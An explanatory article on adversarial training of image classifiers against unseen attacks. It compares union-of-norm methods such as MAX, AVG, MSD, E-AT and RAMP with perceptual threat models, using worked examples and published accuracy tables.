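# Adversarial training against unseen attacks: unions of perturbation sets compared with broader perceptual distances

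## What is an unseen attack, and why does ordinary adversarial training fail against it?

An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. In adversarial training, the standard defence, developers attack their own model while they train it and teach it the correct label for each altered image the attack produces. This makes the model considerably harder to fool with the kind of alteration used in training, but it often helps very little against other kinds, which a real attacker is free to use. An attack that uses a kind of alteration not used in training is called an unseen (or "unforeseen") attack.

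A claim that a model is robust is meaningful only if it specifies which alterations it covers. In computer security, that specification is called a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, list its usual ingredients as the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that a defence without a threat model is often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify, since an unrestricted attacker can replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat. Work on unseen attacks mostly assumes that the attacker can inspect every parameter of the model, and varies only the attacker's capabilities. "Threat model" here therefore means the rule that determines which altered versions of an input the attacker may use. The set of all versions the rule allows for a given image is called its perturbation set.

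The usual rules limit the size of the change, which is measured by applying a norm to the value-by-value differences between the altered image and the original. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest difference, ignoring signs. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences. For a given norm and radius ε, the images at a distance of at most ε from the original form an ℓp ball.

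### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, the loss L being a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, E the average over images, and S the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is the training that responds to it. A small loss at the worst δ in S guarantees a small loss at every δ in S, whatever search algorithm the attacker uses. But the objective doesn't cover changes outside S, so a model can satisfy it perfectly and still fail on those. Mądry and colleagues took S to be an ℓ∞ ball and suggested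 more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity for future research.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ ball, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point in the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gives, for every value in the image, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply.
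3. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry, and move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Clip. Any value that now differs from its original by more than ε goes back to the nearest permitted value, and so does any value outside the valid range for pixels.
5. Repeat from step 2.

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale of pixel values, with seven steps of size 2. Suppose a value is 100 in the original image and the random start changes it to 105. If its gradient is positive, the first step moves it to 107 and the second to 109, which clipping reduces to 108. It then stays at 108 until the gradient turns negative.

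Step 3 uses the sign of the gradient because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately. Changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the attack can use the full step even where the gradient is faint. An ℓ2 limit applies to all the values together, so the attack steps along the gradient itself, changing values most where the gradient is steepest, and the projection shrinks the whole change if it is too long. As a result, an ℓ∞ attack tends to spread a faint texture over the entire picture, while an ℓ2 attack can concentrate on a few places.

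Training then updates θ on the attacked image and its correct label, as it would for any other example. To check that PGD was getting close to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly (its clean accuracy) and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack (its robust accuracy under that attack). The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training.

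They also tried training with a weaker, one-step attack at the same radius. The network overfitted to the narrow range of images this attack produces and had no robustness to PGD. Training and testing used the same perturbation set and differed only in how the attack searched it, which gives some idea of how closely a model can fit the attack it trains on.

### Two balls around one picture

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. On that scale, the standard ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, or about 0.031. An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 moves the image to a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. Its ℓ2 distance from the original is then 8/255 × √3072, about 1.74, and its ℓ1 distance is 8/255 × 3072, about 96. A common ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so the corner lies outside the ℓ2 ball, at about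 three and a half times its radius.

If a single value instead changes by 0.5 and the other 3,071 stay the same, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances are both exactly 0.5. That is just inside the ℓ2 ball but about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit, so neither ball contains the other.

Enlarging one ball until it contains the other is a poor remedy. An ℓ2 ball that contains the whole ℓ∞ ball needs a radius of 1.74, which is enough to turn a black pixel white in all three colours (√3 is about 1.73). An ℓ∞ ball that contains the ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 0.5, which lets the attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey. Mądry and colleagues made this last point in criticising an earlier evaluation at an even larger radius. The ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 does contain a small ℓ∞ ball, of radius about 2.3/255, so partial protection should carry over between norms.

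Some changes that people barely notice lie far outside all of these balls. For example, suppose an image's left half is black and its right half is white. Sliding it sideways by one pixel flips one column of 32 pixels, which changes 96 values by 1 each and gives an ℓ2 distance of about 9.8.

In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used this observation to build StAdv, an attack that moves pixels instead of repainting them. Each pixel of the altered image takes its colour from a slightly displaced point in the original, often less than a pixel away. If that point falls between pixels, the attack blends the four nearest. An optimiser searches for displacements that push the model towards a wrong label. It is penalised when neighbouring pixels move differently, so edges bend slightly and do not break up. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online workers pairs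 of original and altered photographs for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers picked the altered one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the difference.

An attack can also change an image's colours. ReColorAdv, introduced in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), applies one function from colours to colours to every pixel, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. All the reds might become slightly lighter, for instance. A cap limits how far any colour may move, and a smoothness penalty makes similar colours move in similar ways. Because shapes and shading survive, the cap can be looser than an ℓ∞ radius before the change becomes noticeable.

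### What training on one attack leaves open

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) measured how well training against one of these four attack types protects against the others. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers, which use a standard 50-layer design, on CIFAR-10 against one attack at a time and tested each classifier against all four. The ℓ∞ radius was 8/255, and the ℓ2 radius was 1, twice the value in the worked example above. The last column gives union accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under every attack in the list.

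| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |

*Accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, from Laidlaw and colleagues.*

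The ℓ∞-trained model keeps 49.0% accuracy under the attack it was trained against, 19.2% under ℓ2 and 4.8% under StAdv. A model trained against StAdv keeps 53.9% under it, so StAdv is no harder to resist than the other attacks for a model trained on it, and the 4.8% is not simply due to a stronger attack setting. The StAdv-trained model has almost no protection against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks.

Training against one attack sometimes protects against others. Both norm-trained models hold up well against ReColorAdv, and the ℓ∞-trained model does better against ReColorAdv than against ℓ∞ attacks. A plausible reason is that ReColorAdv limits how far each colour may move, which keeps its images fairly near the ℓ∞ ball, whereas StAdv has no such limit. But a model trained on ReColorAdv has only 8.5% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. Partial transfer also gives little protection against an attacker who can choose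 any of the four attacks, since the ℓ∞-trained model resists all of them on 1.0% of images.

Xiao and colleagues had earlier found a milder version of the same failure. Against two CIFAR-10 networks trained with ℓ∞ PGD, StAdv succeeded 49% and 32% of the time, while the two pixel-value attacks they compared it with reached at most 23% and 15%. They formulated StAdv to produce one chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, and this may explain part of the difference between their figures and those in the table.

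Testing each attack at only one size can mislead, because a model may score well or poorly just because that size was too small or too large. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) therefore used six or seven sizes of each attack type, for 32 attacks in total. The types were ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, an elastic warp similar to StAdv, and a JPEG attack that alters the frequency coefficients of a compressed image. They ran these attacks against ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-100, a full-resolution, 100-class subset of ImageNet, and drew only conclusions that did not depend on how sizes are matched across attack types.

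Elastic training transferred poorly, and beyond a certain strength it raised accuracy against large elastic warps but lowered it against every other type of attack. Training on ℓ2 gave slightly lower accuracy than training on ℓ∞ against ℓ∞ attacks, and higher accuracy against everything else. The CIFAR-10 table shows a similar pattern, except that the ℓ∞-trained model is slightly more accurate against ReColorAdv. So the choice of norm matters for unseen attacks, and ℓ∞, the most widely used norm, appears to be the weaker of the two.

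The problem also affects classifiers that detect malicious software. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) examines detectors that adapt as that software changes over time, using two attacks. PGD slightly perturbs every pixel of the detector's input, while MalGuise makes sparse changes to the program itself and preserves its structure. Training on MalGuise gave no robustness to PGD, and training on PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise, even at four times the radius. The paper concludes that robustness is a property of a model and a threat together, not of the model alone.

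### From one radius to another

Even when the type of attack stays the same, a model can face larger perturbations than it was trained on. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at five ℓ∞ radii, including zero, and tested each classifier at all five radii with 20-step PGD. These are the results for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50.

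| Training radius | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

*Accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at each test radius, from Hou and Liu.*

Hou and Liu conclude that robustness learned at one radius generalises poorly to others, which is true for larger radii but less well supported for smaller ones. The model trained at 1/255 drops from 86.8% accuracy at that radius to 20.5% at 8/255. But a small ball sits inside a larger one with the same centre, so training at 8/255 also covers smaller radii. At 4/255, the model trained at 8/255 even does slightly better than the one trained at 4/255 (65.7% against 65.5%). However, it loses accuracy on clean and lightly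 altered images, including eleven points on clean ones.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) roughly tested whether developers could accept that drawback and train on a very large ℓ∞ ball to protect against other attack types too. The researchers scored each model against an attack by adding up its accuracy at six strengths and dividing by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training on that attack achieves at those strengths. A score of 100 means the model does as well as models trained on that attack. They then averaged the scores for six attacks outside the training set: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, and adversarially optimised fog, snow and Gabor noise.

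An undefended ImageNet-100 model averaged 14.0 over the unseen attacks. Training with ℓ∞ changes of up to 4 on the 0–255 scale raised that average to 42.3. Raising the maximum change from 4 to 32 increased the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the average over the unseen attacks to 31.8 and clean accuracy from 83.9% to 70.8%. Anyone who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have seen an improvement. The best ℓ2-trained model averaged 50.7 over the unseen attacks, again higher than every ℓ∞-trained model.

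### Three senses of "unseen"

Researchers have used the word for at least three situations, and a defence can do well in one of them and badly in another.

An unseen attack most commonly means a new type of attack. In Kang and colleagues' benchmark, an unforeseen attack is one that the defence's designer did not know about and that does not change the label a person would give. Visible fog counts as one. Laidlaw and colleagues also mean attack types absent from training, but only those whose changes people cannot perceive.

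"Unseen" can also mean a familiar type of attack at a larger radius. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, give the example of a model trained on ℓ2 changes up to 0.50 that meets one of 0.51. No model can be expected to withstand changes of any size, so the reasonable aim is for accuracy to decline gradually past the training radius. They also sort problems by how much the defender knows about the test attacks. With full knowledge, the defender trains on the same attacks used in testing. With partial knowledge, the defender knows some of them. With no knowledge, the defender knows none of them, as when a defender prepares for imperceptible changes and the attacker puts a visible patch on the image. Dai and colleagues regard partial knowledge as the realistic case for images, because attackers can still use known attacks alongside new ones.

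*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives the strictest definition, calling an adversary unforeseen only if its perturbation sets strictly contain the ones used in training. Because the attacker can still use every training perturbation, the worst-case loss at test time cannot be lower than the worst-case loss on the training sets, and the difference between the two is the loss added by the extra perturbations. If the attacker's sets instead lie inside the training sets, the adversary is foreseen, and the guarantee of adversarial training covers it.

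By this definition, an ℓ2 ball is not an unforeseen threat to a model trained on the ℓ∞ ball of the worked example, because neither ball contains the other, but an attacker allowed to use either ball is an unforeseen threat. The definition also affects how to read claims of success, since a model trained on a very broad set may resist a supposedly new attack that the set already includes. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal point out that the training set in the perceptual method of Laidlaw and colleagues contains a large portion of the threat models used to test it.

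Two strategies try to defend against unseen attacks by changing the set S in the training objective. Union training takes several perturbation sets that researchers already have attacks for, such as ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls, and trains on the worst altered image found in any of them. The other strategy replaces the norm with a broader distance, usually a neural network's estimate of how different two images look to people, so that S contains every image within a fixed distance of the original.

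## How is a model trained against a union of perturbation sets?

If B1, B2 and B∞ are an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ ball around the same image, the objective of union training is

min over θ of E [ max over δ in B1 ∪ B2 ∪ B∞ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Each ball has its own radius, usually 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. At these sizes, no ball contains another. An ℓ1 radius of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white in all three colour channels. For each image, the attacker may choose whichever ball allows the most damaging perturbation, but the perturbation has to stay inside that ball.

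The maximum loss over a union is the largest of the maximum losses over the separate sets. If developers could find the exact worst case in each of the three balls, they would only have to compare three losses. But PGD finds approximate worst cases, and the training algorithms differ mainly in how they use a limited number of PGD steps.

### Running every attack, or one at random

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proposed the two simplest algorithms, MAX and AVG, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Both run a separate PGD attack in each ball. MAX then trains only on the altered image with the highest loss, while AVG trains on all the altered images and averages their losses.

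Suppose the three attacks on an image reach losses of 2.1, 2.0 and 0.4. MAX trains on the first and ignores the second, which is nearly as harmful. AVG trains on all three, so it gives a third of the weight to an attack the model already resists. MAX approximates the worst case over the union, which is what union accuracy measures. AVG lowers the average loss across attack types, which can still leave the model weak against one type. Tramèr and Boneh consider the worst case the more natural measure for security because an attacker will choose whichever attack works best.

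Running three attacks per image takes about three times as long as running one. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) avoided this with stochastic adversarial training, which picks one of the three norms at random for each batch of images and runs only that attack. Averaged over many batches, its updates point in the same direction as AVG's. Madaan and colleagues also train a noise generator, as Croce and Hein (2022) describe in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. The generator learns to produce the most useful noise to add to training images, and they penalise the classifier when its predictions on the clean, noisy and attacked versions of an image disagree.

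### The steepest step in each norm

PGD follows the gradient's sign for ℓ∞ and the gradient itself for ℓ2 because each gives the steepest step in its norm. If g is the gradient of the loss and α is the step size, the steepest step is the vector v of norm at most α that maximises v · g. The solutions below are standard. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) gives them along with the projections that bring a change δ back into its ball.

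| Norm | Steepest step | Projection onto the ball of radius ε |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Move every value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign | Clip every value of δ to between −ε and ε |
| ℓ2 | Move along g, rescaled to length α | If δ is longer than ε, rescale it to length ε |
| ℓ1 | Move only the value with the largest gradient, by α | If the total change exceeds ε, shrink every value of δ by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the total is ε |

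For an image with three values and a gradient of (4, −2, 1), the steps of size 1 are (1, −1, 1) in ℓ∞, about (0.87, −0.44, 0.22) in ℓ2, and (1, 0, 0) in ℓ1. The ℓ1 step changes only the first value because a unit of change adds the same amount to the ℓ1 norm in any value, and it has the most effect where the gradient is largest in magnitude.

This makes plain ℓ1 PGD very slow. Each step runs the whole network forwards and backwards to compute a gradient, then changes only one value, so a ten-step attack changes at most ten of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The attack can also get stuck. If the chosen value is already at 0 or 1, the limits of the pixel range, the step has no effect and the next step may choose the same value again.

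Tramèr and Boneh therefore designed the Sparse ℓ1 Descent attack (SLIDE), which changes many values at once but still far from all of them. At each step it

1. discards any value that would leave the valid pixel range,
2. selects the values whose gradients are largest, for instance the top 1%, which is about 31 values in a CIFAR-10 image,
3. moves all the selected values by the same amount, each in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that the changes add up to the step size, and
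4. projects the result back onto the ℓ1 ball.

In tests on undefended models, SLIDE raised the loss far more effectively than single-value steps. When Tramèr and Boneh selected the same fraction of values in every training attack, the model overfitted to attacks of that sparsity, so they drew the fraction at random between 0.5% and 20% for each attack. They also used 20 steps for ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 for ℓ∞, because 10 steps made the ℓ1 attack too weak. Maini and colleagues use a similar ℓ1 step that changes a random number of values between 5 and 20.

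### Multi steepest descent

MAX keeps its three attacks apart from start to finish. Maini and colleagues merged them into a single attack called multi steepest descent (MSD), which considers all three norms at every step:

```
Inputs: model θ, image x, label y,
        a radius ε_p and a step size α_p for each p in {1, 2, ∞}

δ ← 0
repeat T times:
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
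    for each p in {1, 2, ∞}:
        δ_p ← δ + steepest step for norm p, of size α_p, given g
        δ_p ← projection of δ_p onto the ℓp ball of radius ε_p
    δ ← whichever of δ_1, δ_2, δ_∞ has the highest loss
return δ
```

Training then updates θ on x + δ as usual. Because each candidate ends with a projection, δ always lies in at least one of the balls, and so in the union. It can move from one ball to another during the attack, for example by taking ℓ2 steps first and finishing with ℓ1 steps if those raise the loss more.

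Switching norms between steps can undo earlier progress. Suppose ℓ1 steps have changed one value by 0.8. The ℓ∞ candidate clips that change to about 0.03, so it is chosen only if small changes to the other values raise the loss by more than the clipping lowers it. Picking the best single step each time also doesn't guarantee the best final result. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that MAX would be optimal if each of its attacks found the true worst case in its ball, so any advantage of MSD must come from searching better with imperfect attacks.

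MSD takes less compute than MAX for the same number of steps. All three candidates use the same gradient, so each step takes three forward passes to compare losses but only one backward pass. Croce and Hein estimate that MSD takes roughly twice as much compute as ordinary adversarial training, while MAX and AVG take nearly three times as much.

### The first comparison

Maini and colleagues compared the three algorithms on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with radii of 0.03 (ℓ∞), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 12 (ℓ1), and a four-layer network on MNIST with radii of 0.3, 2 and 10. They tested each model on 1,000 images with 15 attacks, most of them restarted ten times.

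| Trained with | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| MAX | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

*Accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, from Maini and colleagues.*

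| Trained with | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1 | 90.3 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| ℓ2 only | 99.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 | 43.4 | 0.4 |
| ℓ1 only | 99.3 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| MAX | 98.6 | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| AVG | 99.1 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| MSD | 98.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |

*Accuracy in percent on MNIST, from Maini and colleagues.*

Every model trained against a union has higher union accuracy than any model trained against a single norm. On CIFAR-10, AVG is slightly more accurate than MSD against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, but MSD has higher union accuracy because its weakest result, 48.0% against ℓ∞, is better than AVG's 42.5%. AVG does better than MAX on CIFAR-10 but worse on MNIST, so neither is reliably the better choice.

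MAX and AVG also needed more tuning than MSD. On CIFAR-10, both did best when Maini and colleagues trained them with an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 and tested them at 0.5. On MNIST, AVG needed a larger ℓ1 radius in training than in testing, and MAX needed a stronger ℓ1 attack and early stopping. Across all the training settings they tried on MNIST, only 10% of the MAX runs exceeded 40% union accuracy, while about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%. Changing the relative step sizes shifted the balance between norms predictably with MSD, but not with MAX or AVG.

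### Gradient masking

Much of the trouble on MNIST comes from gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop being useful to an attack without the model becoming robust. Tramèr and Boneh traced it to the first layer of the network.

Nearly all MNIST pixels are either 0 (black background) or 1 (white digit). A network trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 learns filters that act as thresholds. One kind of filter outputs zero unless the pixel value exceeds 0.3. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise a background pixel to 0.3 at most, so the filter's output stays at zero. A second kind, with its threshold at 0.7, handles white pixels in much the same way. The network's ℓ∞ robustness is real because these filters in effect round off small changes.

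An ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 2 can instead, for example, turn four background pixels completely white, which pushes them past the threshold and can change the answer. PGD has difficulty finding the right four. The filter is flat at a pixel value of 0, so a slight change to the pixel has no effect on the filter's output and the gradient through it is zero. As the attacker moves away from the original image, the loss stays level and then jumps, so PGD has no gradient to guide it toward the jump.

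Gradient-free attacks can find it because they use only the model's answers. The Boundary Attack starts with an image the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the answer wrong. The Pointwise Attack starts with heavy noise and restores individual pixels as long as the answer stays wrong. Both attacks start on the far side of the step. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network had 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack. For ℓ1 changes, its accuracy was 66.9% under SLIDE but only 15.0% under the Pointwise Attack.

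A network trained on ℓ2 PGD scored 74.7% under that attack, less than the ℓ∞-trained network's 78.1%. Gradient masking would therefore have met the ℓ2 training objective better than the genuine robustness the ℓ2-trained network learned. Training on ℓ2 alone happened not to produce masking, but training on the union does, because the ℓ∞ part encourages threshold filters, which also lower the loss on ℓ1 and ℓ2 PGD. Tramèr and Boneh's MAX model kept 75.7% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but 59.7% under the Boundary Attack, and its union accuracy was 52.4%. They suggest training on gradient-free attacks as one possible solution, though it would take considerable computation.

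Maini and colleagues found the same pattern. Nearly all their MNIST models exceeded 50% accuracy when tested only with gradient-based attacks, and most of the later drop came from a gradient-free attack. Their AVG model fell from 66.5% under ℓ1 PGD to 45.4% under the Pointwise Attack, whereas the MSD model scored about 70% under both. The MSD network also had fewer threshold filters, which fits Tramèr and Boneh's explanation but is only a correlation.

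CIFAR-10 has far fewer pure black and white pixels, but the problem also occurs there. Maini and colleagues' ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 model is 69.1% accurate under the ℓ1 PGD attack used in its training, but only 8.4% accurate under the Pointwise Attack. Croce and Hein later trained a similar network on ℓ1 changes alone and measured 59.5% accuracy under a strong ℓ1 attack. The earlier model's low accuracy was therefore probably due to its training procedure rather than the ℓ1 norm itself.

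### Training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein's extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT) uses only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. The justification is a geometrical argument that training on these two also covers the norms in between, including ℓ2.

The union of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls does not by itself cover the usual ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. For example, suppose one value of a CIFAR-10 image changes by slightly more than 8/255, and a total change of about 12 is spread evenly over the other 3,071 values. The resulting image lies just outside both balls, but its ℓ2 distance from the original is only about 0.22.

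The convex hull of the two balls is much larger. It consists of both balls and every point on a straight line between a point in one and a point in the other. A linear classifier divides the space of images with a single flat boundary, so if two points lie on the correct side, the whole line between them does too. A linear classifier that is correct on both balls is therefore correct on their entire convex hull. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull has a radius of roughly √(ε1 × ε∞), where ε1 and ε∞ are the radii of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls. For radii of 12 and 8/255, that is just over 0.6, which is larger than the standard ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

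A simple example shows why a model that resists the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks can also resist the ℓ2 attack. Suppose a linear classifier gives equal weight to k of the values in an image and ignores the rest. Measured in units of that weight, an ℓ1 attack of radius 12 can shift the classifier's score by 12, an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255 by k × 8/255, and an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5 by 0.5 × √k. The ℓ2 attack shifts the score more than the ℓ1 attack only if k is above 576, and more than the ℓ∞ attack only if k is below about 254. No k satisfies both conditions, so the ℓ2 attack is never the strongest of the three. With an ℓ2 radius of 0.7, it would be the strongest for k from about 294 to 498, and robustness to the other two attacks would no longer ensure robustness to it.

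Many deep networks are piecewise linear, so Croce and Hein conjectured that the argument would hold approximately for them. To test this, they trained models with several pairs of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 radii, from 16/255 with 6 to 4/255 with 24. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the convex hull is about the same size for every pair, while the radius of the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union ranges from 0.13 to 0.44. All the models had similar ℓ2 robustness, as expected from the convex-hull argument.

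E-AT runs one attack per batch, so it takes about as much compute as ordinary adversarial training. It chooses between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ at random, with probabilities proportional to the model's recent error under each. If the model fails on 60% of images under ℓ1 and 40% under ℓ∞, each batch has a 60% chance of getting the ℓ1 attack.

This makes it practical to convert a model already trained against one norm. Croce and Hein took a very large CIFAR-10 network with 65.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 8.1% under ℓ1. After three epochs of E-AT (an epoch is one pass through the training images), its ℓ1 accuracy had risen to 58.3% and its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy had fallen by 11.3 points. On ImageNet, with radii of 4/255, 2 and 255, a single epoch raised the union accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 from 0.0% to 21.7% and lowered its clean accuracy by 4.9 points.

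### The same algorithms under stronger attacks

Since 2020, many researchers have tested defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, the Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein retrained all the union methods on the same ResNet-18 architecture at the standard radii (8/255, 0.5 and 12). They tested them with the two APGD attacks, which they had earlier found sufficient for adversarially trained models.

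| Trained with | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 151 |
| Random choice | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 | 161 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 479 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 160 |

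*Accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 after training from scratch, from Croce and Hein. They measured the times while fine-tuning the same network design.*

MSD's twelve-point lead over MAX has disappeared. MSD dropped from 47.0% to 43.9%, which a stronger attack and a slightly larger ℓ∞ radius could explain. MAX rose from 34.9% to 44.0%, and neither change can raise a score, so Croce and Hein must have trained it better. The original gap seems to have come more from the difficulty of tuning MAX than from a limit on its accuracy. MSD still reaches the same accuracy in about two-thirds of the time MAX takes.

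Random choice matches AVG almost exactly in a third of the training time, as expected if its updates average out to the same thing. E-AT is about as fast as random choice and scores two points higher. The two algorithms that train on the worst case score another point and a half higher than E-AT, but take two to three times as long per epoch.

Even for a single model, measured accuracy depends on the test attacks. Maini and colleagues tested their MSD-trained MNIST model with the attacks from Tramèr and Boneh's evaluation, without restarts, and measured 65.2% union accuracy. With their own larger set of attacks and ten restarts, they measured 58.4%. They estimate that restarts alone lower accuracy by 5 to 10 points across all their models.

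### RAMP

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) found that an ℓ∞-trained model lost much of its ℓ∞ robustness within one epoch of fine-tuning on ℓ1 attacks, and that E-AT had the same problem. Their method, whose name stands for robustness against multiple perturbations, adds a penalty to prevent this loss.

For each image, RAMP runs an ℓ∞ attack and an ℓ1 attack and, like MAX, trains on the worse of the two results. If the model still classifies the image correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, RAMP also adds a penalty that grows with the difference between the model's class probabilities on the two altered versions. The penalty trains the model to give the ℓ1-altered version class probabilities close to those it already gives the ℓ∞-altered one, so that it keeps its ℓ∞ robustness on these images.

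When training from scratch, RAMP also tries to recover some clean accuracy. In every epoch it trains one copy of the model on clean images and another on attacked images, then compares the directions of their updates layer by layer. It mixes part of the clean update into the adversarial one if the directions roughly agree, and drops the clean update for that layer if they conflict.

A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with RAMP reached 44.6% union accuracy under the full AutoAttack. Jiang and Singh compare this with the 44.0% that Croce and Hein reported for MAX, but both figures vary by more than half a point between training runs, so the two methods are effectively tied on accuracy. On the same hardware, RAMP is faster than MAX (157 seconds per epoch against 219) but slower than E-AT (78 seconds).

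The gains over E-AT are clearer when fine-tuning larger models.

| Model | E-AT: clean | E-AT: union | RAMP: clean | RAMP: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.3 | 47.9 | 89.2 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 89.6 | 51.6 | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 58.2 | 17.8 | 55.6 | 20.9 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 68.4 | 23.4 | 66.0 | 29.1 |

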